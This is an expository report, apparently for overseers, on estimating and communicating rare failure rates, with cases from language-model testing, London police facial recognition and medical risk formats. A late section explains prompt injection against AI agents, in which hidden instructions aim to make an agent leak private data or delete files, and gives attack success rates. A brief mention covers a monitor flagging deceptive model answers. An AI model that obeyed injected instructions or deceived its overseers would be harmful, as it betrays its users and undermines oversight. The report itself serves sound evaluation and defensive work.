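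The experiments used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

Choosing the wrong curve causes much larger errors. The same study also fitted a log-normal distribution, a common curve that is bell-shaped on a transformed scale, to all the results instead of the ten highest, so ordinary requests dominated the fit. Its forecasts of how often requests would exceed a chosen failure probability were off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 on average, compared with six or seven for the straight-line method, mainly because the log-normal curve underestimated the tail.

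The forecasts have no uncertainty ranges, and they assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test. Users who change their requests in response to the model would break that assumption. The study suggests extending the line to billions of requests, which it describes as only slightly more extrapolation. That may be right, but the experiments didn't test forecasts at that scale.

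### Comparing estimates with the truth

A researcher who compares these methods has to decide which errors matter most. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with

penalty = r − ln(r) − 1, where r = true rate / estimated rate

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits safety decisions, where underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. But the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest events.

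*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a score that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. On Wu and Hilton's small models, the best-scoring method depended on this penalty, so a claim that one method is the most accurate means little unless it states the penalty used. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new splitting method did best on two of the three models and tied on the other. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, Wu and Hilton's recombination method beat the splitting method because recombination tends to overestimate.

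Even the "true" rates in this comparison are uncertain. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 48%.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem for events in which a chosen token appears somewhere in the output. They added up the probability the model gave that token at each step instead of waiting for it to appear, and so knew even the rarest rates to within about 1%. Their estimator trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then applies importance sampling. They tested 319 events, with rates as low as 1 in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

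For 60 events on the smaller model with rates below 1 in 10 million, 128 outputs were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. These estimates are crude, but ordinary testing would need between tens of millions and a few billion outputs to match them, depending on how rare the event is. Even including the 38,400 outputs needed to train the copy for each event, the method used over 800 times less computing than ordinary testing for events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. The saving fell to at most 35-fold when three tokens had to appear in a set order, and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. Those events were less rare, which reduces the saving, but any-order events can also occur in more ways, and the copy has to cover them all. Harmful behaviour in a real product can probably occur in many more ways.

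### A narrow interval around the wrong number

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested a method on a more realistic failure, insecure computer code. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, after it was trained to write a secure version of the code. In their opening example, 2,000 outputs from before this training and 2,000 from after it typically contain no failures, so a test of that size can't show whether the training helped.

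ALE creates modified versions of the model in which the failure is more common, and finds one where about a thousand outputs contain enough failures to count. It measures how fast the logarithm of the failure rate is changing at that point and extends a straight line back to the original model. The same outputs give an importance-sampling estimate as a cross-check. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the straight-line estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates down to a few in 100,000.

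Two of the four exceptions came from longer pieces of code, which can be insecure in several ways. Afterwards, Reichherzer and colleagues checked what share of the real failures took a form that also appeared in the modified model's outputs. The table gives five of their 12 results for longer code, with each estimate as a multiple of the direct count, so 1 is an exact match.

| Direct count, per 10,000 | Straight-line estimate | Importance-sampling estimate | Real failures whose form the test sampled |
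|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 39 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 1.9 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

In the top row, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the direct count. The modified model failed often, but never in the ways the original model fails, and an interval computed from sampled failures can't account for kinds of failure missing from the sample. The next row shows the opposite error, which can happen when one rare failure with a very large weight makes up almost all of the estimate, as the long conversation did in the invented example.

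Comparing the two estimates would have exposed the error in the top row, where they differ by a factor of 100. It would have given less warning in the third row, where both estimates are far too low but within a factor of three of each other.

Standard diagnostics have the same limitation. The effective sample size, a common one, falls when a few failures carry most of the weight. Yang and colleagues warn that it can be high even when the test has missed whole groups of failures, because it uses only the weights of outputs the test produced.

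### Counted or modelled, and for which requests?

An overseer needs to know whether a developer calculated a failure rate by counting failures or estimated it with a statistical model, because the interval means something different in each case. The interval around a counted rate covers chance variation if the tests are independent and the grading is sound. The interval around a modelled rate typically also depends on the assumption that the sampled failures include all the important kinds, or that a trend continues beyond the data. If a developer had reported only the importance-sampling figure from the top row of the table, an overseer expecting 50 million uses would have planned for about 80 failures instead of 6,000.

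Published figures for leading models mostly come from counting observed cases, according to Reichherzer and colleagues. They cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of answers to about 100,000 artificial prompts. An executive or regulator used to such figures could easily mistake a modelled rate for a counted one.

The overseer also needs to know which requests the rate covers. Wu and Hilton's rates apply to random strings of tokens. Liu, Yang, Reichherzer and their colleagues mostly estimate how often a model fails when it answers one fixed prompt repeatedly. Multiplying such a rate by the assistant's weekly traffic makes sense only if the other requests are equally risky.

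*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate harmful-answer rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. It also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, and concluded that the rate for a single request is a poor guide to behaviour in public use. To predict the rate in public use, a developer would have to estimate rates for a representative sample of requests and average them.

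The measured failure rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When each model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. An overseer who saw only the single-answer test would have concluded that the two models were equally safe and that nearly all the requests posed no risk.

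None of these studies tested whether executives or officials can tell a modelled rate from a counted one. They also didn't check an estimate near 1 in a billion for a realistic failure in a large model, because a direct check would take billions of outputs. The evidence for estimates that low comes from single tokens and small models.

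## How does the choice of denominator change the rate?

A correct failure rate can still mislead an overseer who misunderstands its denominator. For live facial recognition in London, two correct rates can be far apart. Police cameras film passersby, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software alerts officers if a face looks enough like one on the list. An alert about the wrong person is a false alert.

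### Seven false alerts at Oxford Circus

In February 2020 the Metropolitan Police (the Met) used the system at Oxford Circus in central London. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes police use of the technology, reports that the cameras saw 8,600 faces and the software produced seven false alerts and one correct one. As natural frequencies, the deployment looks like this:

```
8,600 faces scanned
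├── 8 alerts
│   ├── 1 correct
│   └── 7 false
└── 8,592 without an alert
    ├── people not on the watchlist
    └── people on the watchlist whom the software missed (number unknown)
```

The same seven mistakes give two rates:

false alerts per person scanned = 7 / 8,600 = 0.081%, or about 1 in 1,200

false alerts per alert = 7 / 8 = 87.5%

The second rate is more than 1,000 times the first. The Met reports the first, which follows the official definition in the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the cameras. *Key performance metrics* advises that this rate should be 0.1% or less in most situations, and the rate at Oxford Circus would have met that standard.

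Proponents of counting false alerts per person scanned argue that the rate gives a passer-by's chance of a false alert and doesn't depend on how many wanted people walk past. Big Brother Watch objects that the rate ignores correct alerts. If police scanned 100,000 people and got 17 alerts, all false, they could still report an error rate of 0.017%.

Each side's figure suits a different decision. An official deciding whether to allow the cameras on a busy street needs the rate per person, which at Oxford Circus was about 81 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the rate per alert, as does a commander deciding how much checking should come before a stop.

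Neither rate includes the people the software missed. The College of Policing explains that to measure these misses, a force has to put known people, such as its own staff, on a test watchlist and count how often the software spots them.

The rate per alert also depends on the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Suppose 100 wanted people had walked through Oxford Circus and the software had spotted 89 of them. The same seven false alerts would then have been 7 of 96 alerts, or about 7%, although the software was no better at telling faces apart.

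Two recent pilots come close to this comparison. British Transport Police began scanning faces at London railway stations in February 2026. By late June the force had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which cites the newspaper Metro. The Metropolitan Police's six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, which ended in March 2026, also had one false alert, from 470,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. But the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests in the Croydon pilot.

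| Pilot | False alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts per face | False alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway stations | 1 | 0 | about 1 in 330,000 | 100% |
| Croydon | 1 | at least 170, if each arrest followed one | about 1 in 470,000 | under 1% |

The railway figure of 100% comes from a single alert, so its exact 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The number of wanted people found, which was zero, is probably more useful to an official deciding whether to continue that pilot. In August the force expanded the trial to Underground stations and extended it until November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

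### Four error rates from one trial

Even people who agree to count per alert can get different answers. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the Met's early deployments for the University of Essex and analysed 42 alerts in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. Officers looking at the images rejected 16 alerts as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

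| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that officers rejected on screen | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| People stopped who were the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that nobody confirmed as correct | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| The Met's own error rate | different method | about 0.1% |

Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* reports both the Met's figure and the 81%, which it describes as the share of flagged suspects who were false matches. That overstates the evidence, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 34 people, and Fussey and Murray warn against assuming that all of those alerts were wrong. The share of false alerts was somewhere between 33% (14 of 42) and 81%.

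Most of the 16 alerts that officers rejected were probably false, since some mismatches, such as a difference in age or sex, are easy to see. But officers were often wrong about the alerts they accepted, so their rejections don't prove that an alert was false. The 64% figure avoids this problem because it uses only identity checks. It measures how often a stop was a mistake, which is what matters most to the person stopped, but it covers only the alerts that officers found convincing.

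Pooling deployments can also mislead. Big Brother Watch calculates that about 85% of the Met's alerts from 2016 to May 2023 were false. Its table lists 150 false alerts and 27 correct ones, but 95 of the false alerts came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the Met was using an older algorithm that Fussey and Murray describe as apparently less effective. Without that event, the false share falls to 68%. That still supports the group's argument, but an overseer in 2023 who wanted to know how the current software performed would have needed figures for the recent deployments alone.

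### Where "1 in 6,000" comes from

By 2023 the Met was quoting a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000. The figure comes from a test at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, described in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). About 400 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, roughly 4,000 times in all. The software compared their faces with 178,000 police photographs of other people and produced a false alert on 12 of the passes, a rate of 0.3%, or 1 in 333.

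Real watchlists were much shorter. Each photograph on a watchlist adds a chance of a mistaken match, so Mansfield scaled the rate down in proportion. For a watchlist of 10,000, he divided by 17.8 and got about 1 in 6,000. For a watchlist of 1,000, more typical of South Wales Police, he got 1 in 60,000. All three rates describe the same 12 false alerts, and an overseer needs the watchlist size to tell how any of them applies to a planned deployment.

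The rate of 1 in 6,000 was calculated by scaling, which is reasonable when rates are this low, but it was not observed. With a watchlist of 10,000, the test would have produced fewer than one false alert on average. If the 12 false alerts were independent, the exact 95% interval for the scaled rate runs from about 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 3,400. The real uncertainty is greater because only seven people triggered the 12 alerts, so the alerts were not independent.

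The rate also depends on the threshold, the similarity score at which the software raises an alert. Mansfield's headline figure uses the default of 0.60. At 0.64, the test produced no false alerts, but the software spotted 79% of the people it was supposed to find, down from 85% with the same camera settings. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a threshold of 0.64 and watchlists of about 16,800 for deployments in January. For that combination, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 14,000, if the 4,000 passes were independent. The 1 in 6,000 applies to a different threshold and a shorter watchlist.

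### Three million faces and 2,077 alerts

Field results now provide much better evidence than the laboratory test. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%, or about 1 in 300,000. Critics divide by the number of alerts instead. A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts that number at 2,077, of which 2,067 were correct, so about 0.5% of alerts were false, or 1 in 208.

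The rate of false alerts per face was about 240 times lower than at Oxford Circus, and the share of alerts that were false had fallen from 7 in 8 to 1 in 208. The claim that most of the Met's alerts are wrong was fair in 2020 but no longer is, even when errors are counted per alert, as critics count them.

The critics now also use a different numerator. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, a legal officer at Big Brother Watch pointed out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met made 962 arrests, equivalent to 46% of alerts. Its watchlists also include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are complying. An alert is therefore correct if the software recognised the right person, even if the police had no grounds to arrest them. An overseer weighing the system's value against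 its intrusion on three million people would want to know the number of correct alerts and the number of arrests.

Mislabelling the denominator can cause as much confusion as choosing the wrong one. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes the Met as saying that only 1 in more than 33,000 "potential matches" in 2024 proved inaccurate. A potential match would normally mean an alert, but the Met had only about 2,000 alerts in the year to September 2025, so the figure almost certainly refers to faces scanned. An official who took the wording literally would think the alerts were far more reliable than they were.

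The Met's deployment record lists both the number of faces scanned and the number of alerts, so a reader can calculate the false-alert rate with either denominator. In Ilford on 6 January 2026, for example, the cameras scanned an estimated 18,285 faces and produced 12 alerts, all correct.

### Too few errors to test for bias

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 were for black people. In its annual report, quoted by the BBC, the Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on another denominator, the share of black people among the three million people scanned. The exact 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, so if the ten alerts were independent, the imbalance would be significant unless black people made up at least 44% of those scanned. The Met deletes the biometric data of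 anyone who doesn't trigger an alert, so it would probably have to estimate that share.

Small numbers also weaken the Met's earlier claim that the laboratory study found no bias at a threshold of 0.60 or above. Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the Essex report, objected that this conclusion rested on "just seven false matches". Seven was actually the number of people falsely matched, and they triggered 12 false alerts. Four were Asian, three were black and none was white, although white people made 45% of the passes. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

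With seven people, even a large difference would be hard to detect. Black volunteers made 29% of the passes, so about two of the seven would be black if everyone were equally likely to trigger a false alert. If black people were twice as likely as others to trigger one, about three would be black, which is what Mansfield observed. The test is therefore compatible both with no bias against black people and with a doubling of their risk.

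Mansfield did find a significant difference at a lower threshold, 0.56, where there were more errors to compare. Of the 33 people who triggered false alerts, 22 were black, eight Asian and three white. The imbalance may appear only when the threshold is low, or it may also exist at 0.60, where the seven people who triggered false alerts are too few to show it.

The same difficulty arises in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of different software on the same volunteers. At one operational setting, only three people triggered false alerts, too few for any difference to be significant, and the laboratory classed the software as equitable at that setting. Fewer false alerts are better for everyone, but they also make this kind of standard easier to pass, because differences are rarely significant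 when there are so few errors.

### Users, messages and deliberately hard tests

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. These estimates don't measure how often the model fails.

| Signs of distress | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent, explicit signs only | 0.15% | not given |
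| Suicidal thoughts or intent, explicit or implicit signs | not given | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures differ in what they count as well as in their denominators. The figure for messages uses a broader category, which includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so nobody can calculate from the two figures how many such messages a distressed user sends.

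For psychosis and mania, the category is the same in both columns, but the share of users (0.07%) is seven times the share of messages (0.01%). A user counts if even one of their messages that week shows signs of either, and most of their other messages may be about something else. Suppose 10,000 people each send 50 messages in a week. Then 0.07% of users is seven people, and 0.01% of messages is 50 messages, or about seven from each of them. The share of users would also be higher over a year than over a week, unless the same people showed signs every week.

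OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of people, but at 800 million weekly users, the 0.15% who show signs of suicidal planning or intent would be 1.2 million people. A headline saying that over a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning would be accurate if ChatGPT had at least 667 million weekly users. Reading this as a million cases of ChatGPT causing harm or answering badly would be a serious mistake.

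OpenAI estimates that an update to its model GPT-5 cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. That rate would be the number of substandard replies divided by the total number of replies in these conversations. A 65% cut could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and an overseer would probably react very differently to the two.

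On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automatic grader judged 91% of replies from OpenAI's updated model compliant, up from 77%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately hard conversations do not represent ordinary traffic. The remaining 9% is also a share of test replies, not of users. For both reasons, multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people does not show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal users a week.

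The choice of conversations also changes how large an improvement looks. For psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the share of non-compliant replies on the hard test fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. OpenAI estimates a cut of 65% in real traffic. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Depending on which figure they saw, an executive could reasonably believe that the problem was nearly solved or that most of it remained.

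### One attempt or fifteen

When someone is trying to make a system fail, the number of tries becomes part of the denominator. Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as answering email or browsing the web. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results from 1,130 attacks that the security company Gray Swan and its partners collected in a public competition. The attacks are designed to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or deleting files.

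One attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. If attempts were independent, the formula for at least one failure would give

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

The same comparison is possible for other models in the card:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
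| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Rounding could explain most of the gap for Opus 5, because a true rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% but give a prediction of 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the gap for Sol, where the prediction is almost twice the observed rate.

The likely explanation is that successes cluster in some situations, while nearly every attack fails in the others. Suppose an agent is vulnerable in 1 of every 30 situations, and each attempt there has a 6% chance of working. A single attempt then succeeds 0.2% of the time across all situations. At least one of fifteen attempts succeeds in about 60% of the vulnerable situations and in none of the rest, or 2.0% overall. This matches both results for Opus 5, though other mixtures would too.

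Anthropic also reports a test that shows the clustering directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer. With the model's extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in the same scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If success had been equally likely in every scenario, about nine of the 14 would have had at least one. In a similar test with 40 coding scenarios, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. Those successes occurred in 13 scenarios, compared with about 27 expected if success had been equally likely in each.

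The same coding test gives a failure rate of 0.56% per attempt or 33% per scenario. The choice of denominator can also affect whether a safeguard appears to work. In that test, a filter for injected instructions reduced the share of successful attempts against another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from eight to 11. Both changes may be due to chance, but an executive who saw only one of them would conclude that the filter either helped slightly or made things worse, depending on which.

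Clustering matters most when someone extrapolates from one attempt to many. If attempts on Opus 5 were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 18% of the time. In the example with 1 vulnerable situation in 30, the chance could not exceed 3.3%, however many attempts the attacker made. A real attacker might also learn from each failure and do better than either figure. But Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

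The denominator also matters when no failures are observed. In 129 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so counting scenarios is safer. This gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

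A company buying an agent to read incoming email would want the attack success rate over 15 attempts if one attacker can send 15 messages, and the rate for a single attempt if it expects many attackers to try once each. To estimate how often the agent will be compromised in ordinary work, the company also needs to know what fraction of messages contain an attack. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, the agent would be compromised once in every 5 million messages if 1 in 10,000 contained an attack, and once in every 50,000 if 1 in 100 did.

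## Do frequencies and percentages lead to different judgements?

After choosing a denominator, a developer can present a failure rate to an overseer as a percentage or as a count. Guides to risk communication often recommend counts, but this advice combines two claims. There is good experimental evidence for the first, that natural frequencies (linked counts that keep the base rate visible) help people work out what a positive test or an alert means. The evidence is mixed for the second, that a single rate is easier to understand as "3 in 10,000" than as "0.03%".

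### Working out what an alert means

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on natural frequencies. Sixty students at the University of Salzburg worked on 15 problems similar to the breast-screening example. They reasoned correctly on 16% of the problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as natural frequencies.

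Much of the gain comes from easier arithmetic. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have a virus. A test is positive for 8 of those 10, and for 95 of the 990 people without the virus. So 103 people test positive, and 8 of them are infected. A reader who gets the same facts as probabilities (1%, 80% and 9.6%) has to calculate

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Using counts doesn't by itself save the reader from having to multiply by the base rate. "800 in 1,000 infected people" and "96 in 1,000 uninfected people" are both counts, but they leave out how many people are in each group.

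Even with natural frequencies, most people get Bayesian inference tasks wrong. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found success rates of about 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. The virus example comes from *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* by Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), who stress that the 76% who failed with natural frequencies included medical professionals.

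Schulz and colleagues also tested a rival format in a preregistered randomised trial with 167 medical students and 162 psychology students. This format gives the base rate as odds, here 10 people with the virus to 990 without it. It gives the test's accuracy as a likelihood ratio, the share of infected people who test positive divided by the share of uninfected people who do, which is about 8 in this example. After a positive test, the reader multiplies the first number in the odds by 8, which gives 80 to 990. A second positive test gives 640 to 990, a probability of about 39%, if the two tests' errors are independent.

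Each student worked in both formats, in random order.

| | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Correct after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Median rating of how easy the figures were, from −50 to 50 | 19 | −15 |

Students did better with natural frequencies than with odds on the one-test problem, but worse on the two-test problem. This is because the second test requires the reader to turn "8 out of 10" and "95 out of 990" back into percentages and apply them to the 8 and the 95. Of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with natural frequencies, only 12 also solved the two-test problem, compared with 29 of 71 with odds. Nearly nine in ten students still failed the two-test problem with odds.

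The advantage for one test was also smaller among students who hadn't seen such problems before, and it wasn't statistically significant among the psychology students. An executive with no medical or statistical training may be more like these students than like a fifth-year medical student.

The two-test problem arises in AI monitoring whenever one monitor checks another's flags. The invented assistant's monitor catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of other requests, so its likelihood ratio is 90. With 300 failures in a million requests, a single flag gives odds of 27,000 to 999,700, which matches the share of under 3% calculated earlier from counts. If a second, equally accurate monitor flags the same request, the odds become

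27,000 × 90 to 999,700 = 2,430,000 to 999,700, or about 71%

This holds only if the second monitor's false alarms are unrelated to the first's. Two monitors built on the same model would probably misjudge many of the same requests, so the second flag would add much less evidence.

An overseer rarely has to do these calculations. Trevena and colleagues mention the option of calculating the chance of disease for the patient and reporting only the result. A developer could likewise report that under 3% of the monitor's flags are real failures. Without that figure, an overseer could easily believe that 90% of flags are real because the monitor flags 90% of real failures. The students' most common mistake with natural frequencies after one test was also to give the share of infected people who test positive as the share of people with positive tests who are infected.

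### A single rate as a percentage or a count

Writers tend to credit the success of natural frequencies to counts in general. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026), a review of how doctors explain fracture risk, describes natural frequencies as statements such as "X out of 100 people like you" and calls them consistently easier to understand than percentages. One of the two sources it cites for this is about doctors working out what a positive test means, which is a different task from understanding a single rate. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (Riera, Latorraca and colleagues, 2023) lists "natural frequencies instead of percentages" among the strategies that seem to help. A hospital manager who read only that summary might reasonably apply it to any single rate.

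The two most thorough reviews of formats for single rates cover experiments on patients and other lay people up to 2020. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of how well people find, remember and calculate with a number. In one credible study, people found the right figure in a table about a drug more easily when the table used percentages rather than counts per 1,000. Of two less credible studies, one slightly favoured counts and the other percentages. Another study found no difference in recall. Ancker and colleagues conclude that few of the studies were similar enough to support a strong conclusion.

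A large study provides good evidence that decimals make percentages harder to remember. Recall was best for whole numbers and fell with each digit after the decimal point, up to three. GPT-6 Astra's serious-flag rate of 0.063% has three such digits.

In the companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, the same team looked at how large or worrying a risk seems. It rates the evidence as strong that percentages and counts with a round denominator, such as 100 or 1,000, make no difference. (Its example of two equivalent statements is "a 1% chance and a 10 in 100 chance", so the team made a tenfold error in a review about communicating numbers.)

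Other work disagrees with that finding, in both directions. Trevena and colleagues reported some evidence that counts make a risk seem higher, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), people expected side effects more strongly after reading counts than percentages in three of four invented cases. But in *From numerical to empathy* (2025), an experiment on communication between doctors and patients, people gave higher estimates for unlikely events when they were described as "X%" than as "X in 100". If there is a general difference between percentages and counts, its direction isn't settled.

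### The 1-in-X format

The evidence is much more consistent for the 1-in-X format, where the assistant's rate is written as "1 in 3,333". Ancker and colleagues counted 22 comparisons with other formats. In 16, the same probability seemed larger or more worrying when written as 1 in X, at least under some conditions. The other six showed no such effect. An earlier meta-analysis by Sirota and colleagues, *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (2014), also concluded that the effect is real, though smaller than the first experiments suggested.

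*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) compared four formats for the same risk. People perceived the risk as lowest when it was given as a percentage. Perceived risk was 11 points higher for "x in 100", 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x".

The format may also affect what people do. Ancker and colleagues found at least moderate evidence that it influences health behaviour or intentions. Only two of the other ways of presenting a probability that they examined had evidence this strong: adding anecdotes and describing an outcome as a gain or a loss.

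Comparisons are harder in this format too. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates with a fixed round denominator. OpenAI's test of its coding agents shows why:

| Model | Percentage | Per million tasks | 1-in-X format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% | 627 | 1 in 1,595 |
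| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% | 1,346 | 1 in 743 |

A reader can see from the third column that Astra had 719 fewer serious flags per million tasks. To work this out from the last column, the reader would first have to convert both rates and remember that the larger number belongs to the safer model.

Some people misread the "1 in X" format. Carey, Herrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, asked Australian cancer patients what it meant that 1 in 5 people would have a short-term side effect. Of the 199 who answered, 65% chose only the correct answer of 20%, but 22% thought the risk was 5%. Trevena and colleagues advise writers of patient materials not to use the format for any task. The Metropolitan Police's false-alert rate of "1 in 6,000" uses this format, as do many of the rates that developers and journalists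 quote.

### Denominator neglect

Researchers often explain format effects by denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on the numerator of a ratio and pay too little attention to the denominator. A reader who does this will find 300 failures in a million requests more alarming than 3 in 10,000, although the rate is the same. The COVID-19 experiment fits this explanation, since risks seemed slightly larger when stated out of 1,000 than out of 100.

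Denominator neglect can't explain the 1-in-X effect, because a reader who looked only at numerators would find "1 in 3,333" less worrying than "3 in 10,000", not more. The effect may occur because a numerator of one leads people to picture a single victim, perhaps themselves.

Sometimes people pay too much attention to the denominator. In *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, Price and Matthews (2009) reproduced, for two health threats, a tendency to feel safer when more people face the same threat, even when the stated probability is identical. A user told that 50 million other requests go through the assistant each week might feel safer for no good reason. An overseer who learns the same number may react differently, because each extra request adds to the expected number of failures. The experiment asked people only about their own risk.

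Large denominators may also be harder to understand. Trevena and colleagues report that people understand and remember counts out of 100 better than counts out of 10,000. Carey and colleagues also found fewer correct answers with a larger denominator, but the difference overstates the denominator's effect. When they described a 30% chance of long-term side effects, 61% of patients chose only the correct translation, 3 in 10. When they described a 5% risk of complications, 36% chose "50 out of 1000". However, the second question had another correct answer, that the risk was low but still existed, and some of the 76% of patients who chose it probably stopped there.

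Rare failure rates are hard to report without using small decimals or large denominators. A rate of 3 in a million is 0.0003% as a percentage, or 0.0003 in 100 as a frequency. Expressing it in whole numbers requires a denominator in the hundreds of thousands or more.

### Picturing the cases

Counts can also change a decision by bringing individual cases to mind. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a fictional patient from a psychiatric hospital. When an expert estimated that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When the expert estimated that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one, 41% refused.

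Follow-up work suggested that the percentage made people think of one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the count brought to mind actual attacks. These clinicians assess violence risk for a living, so professional experience doesn't necessarily protect people from the effect. Their task, deciding whether to release someone who might harm others, was also closer to an overseer's than most tasks in this research.

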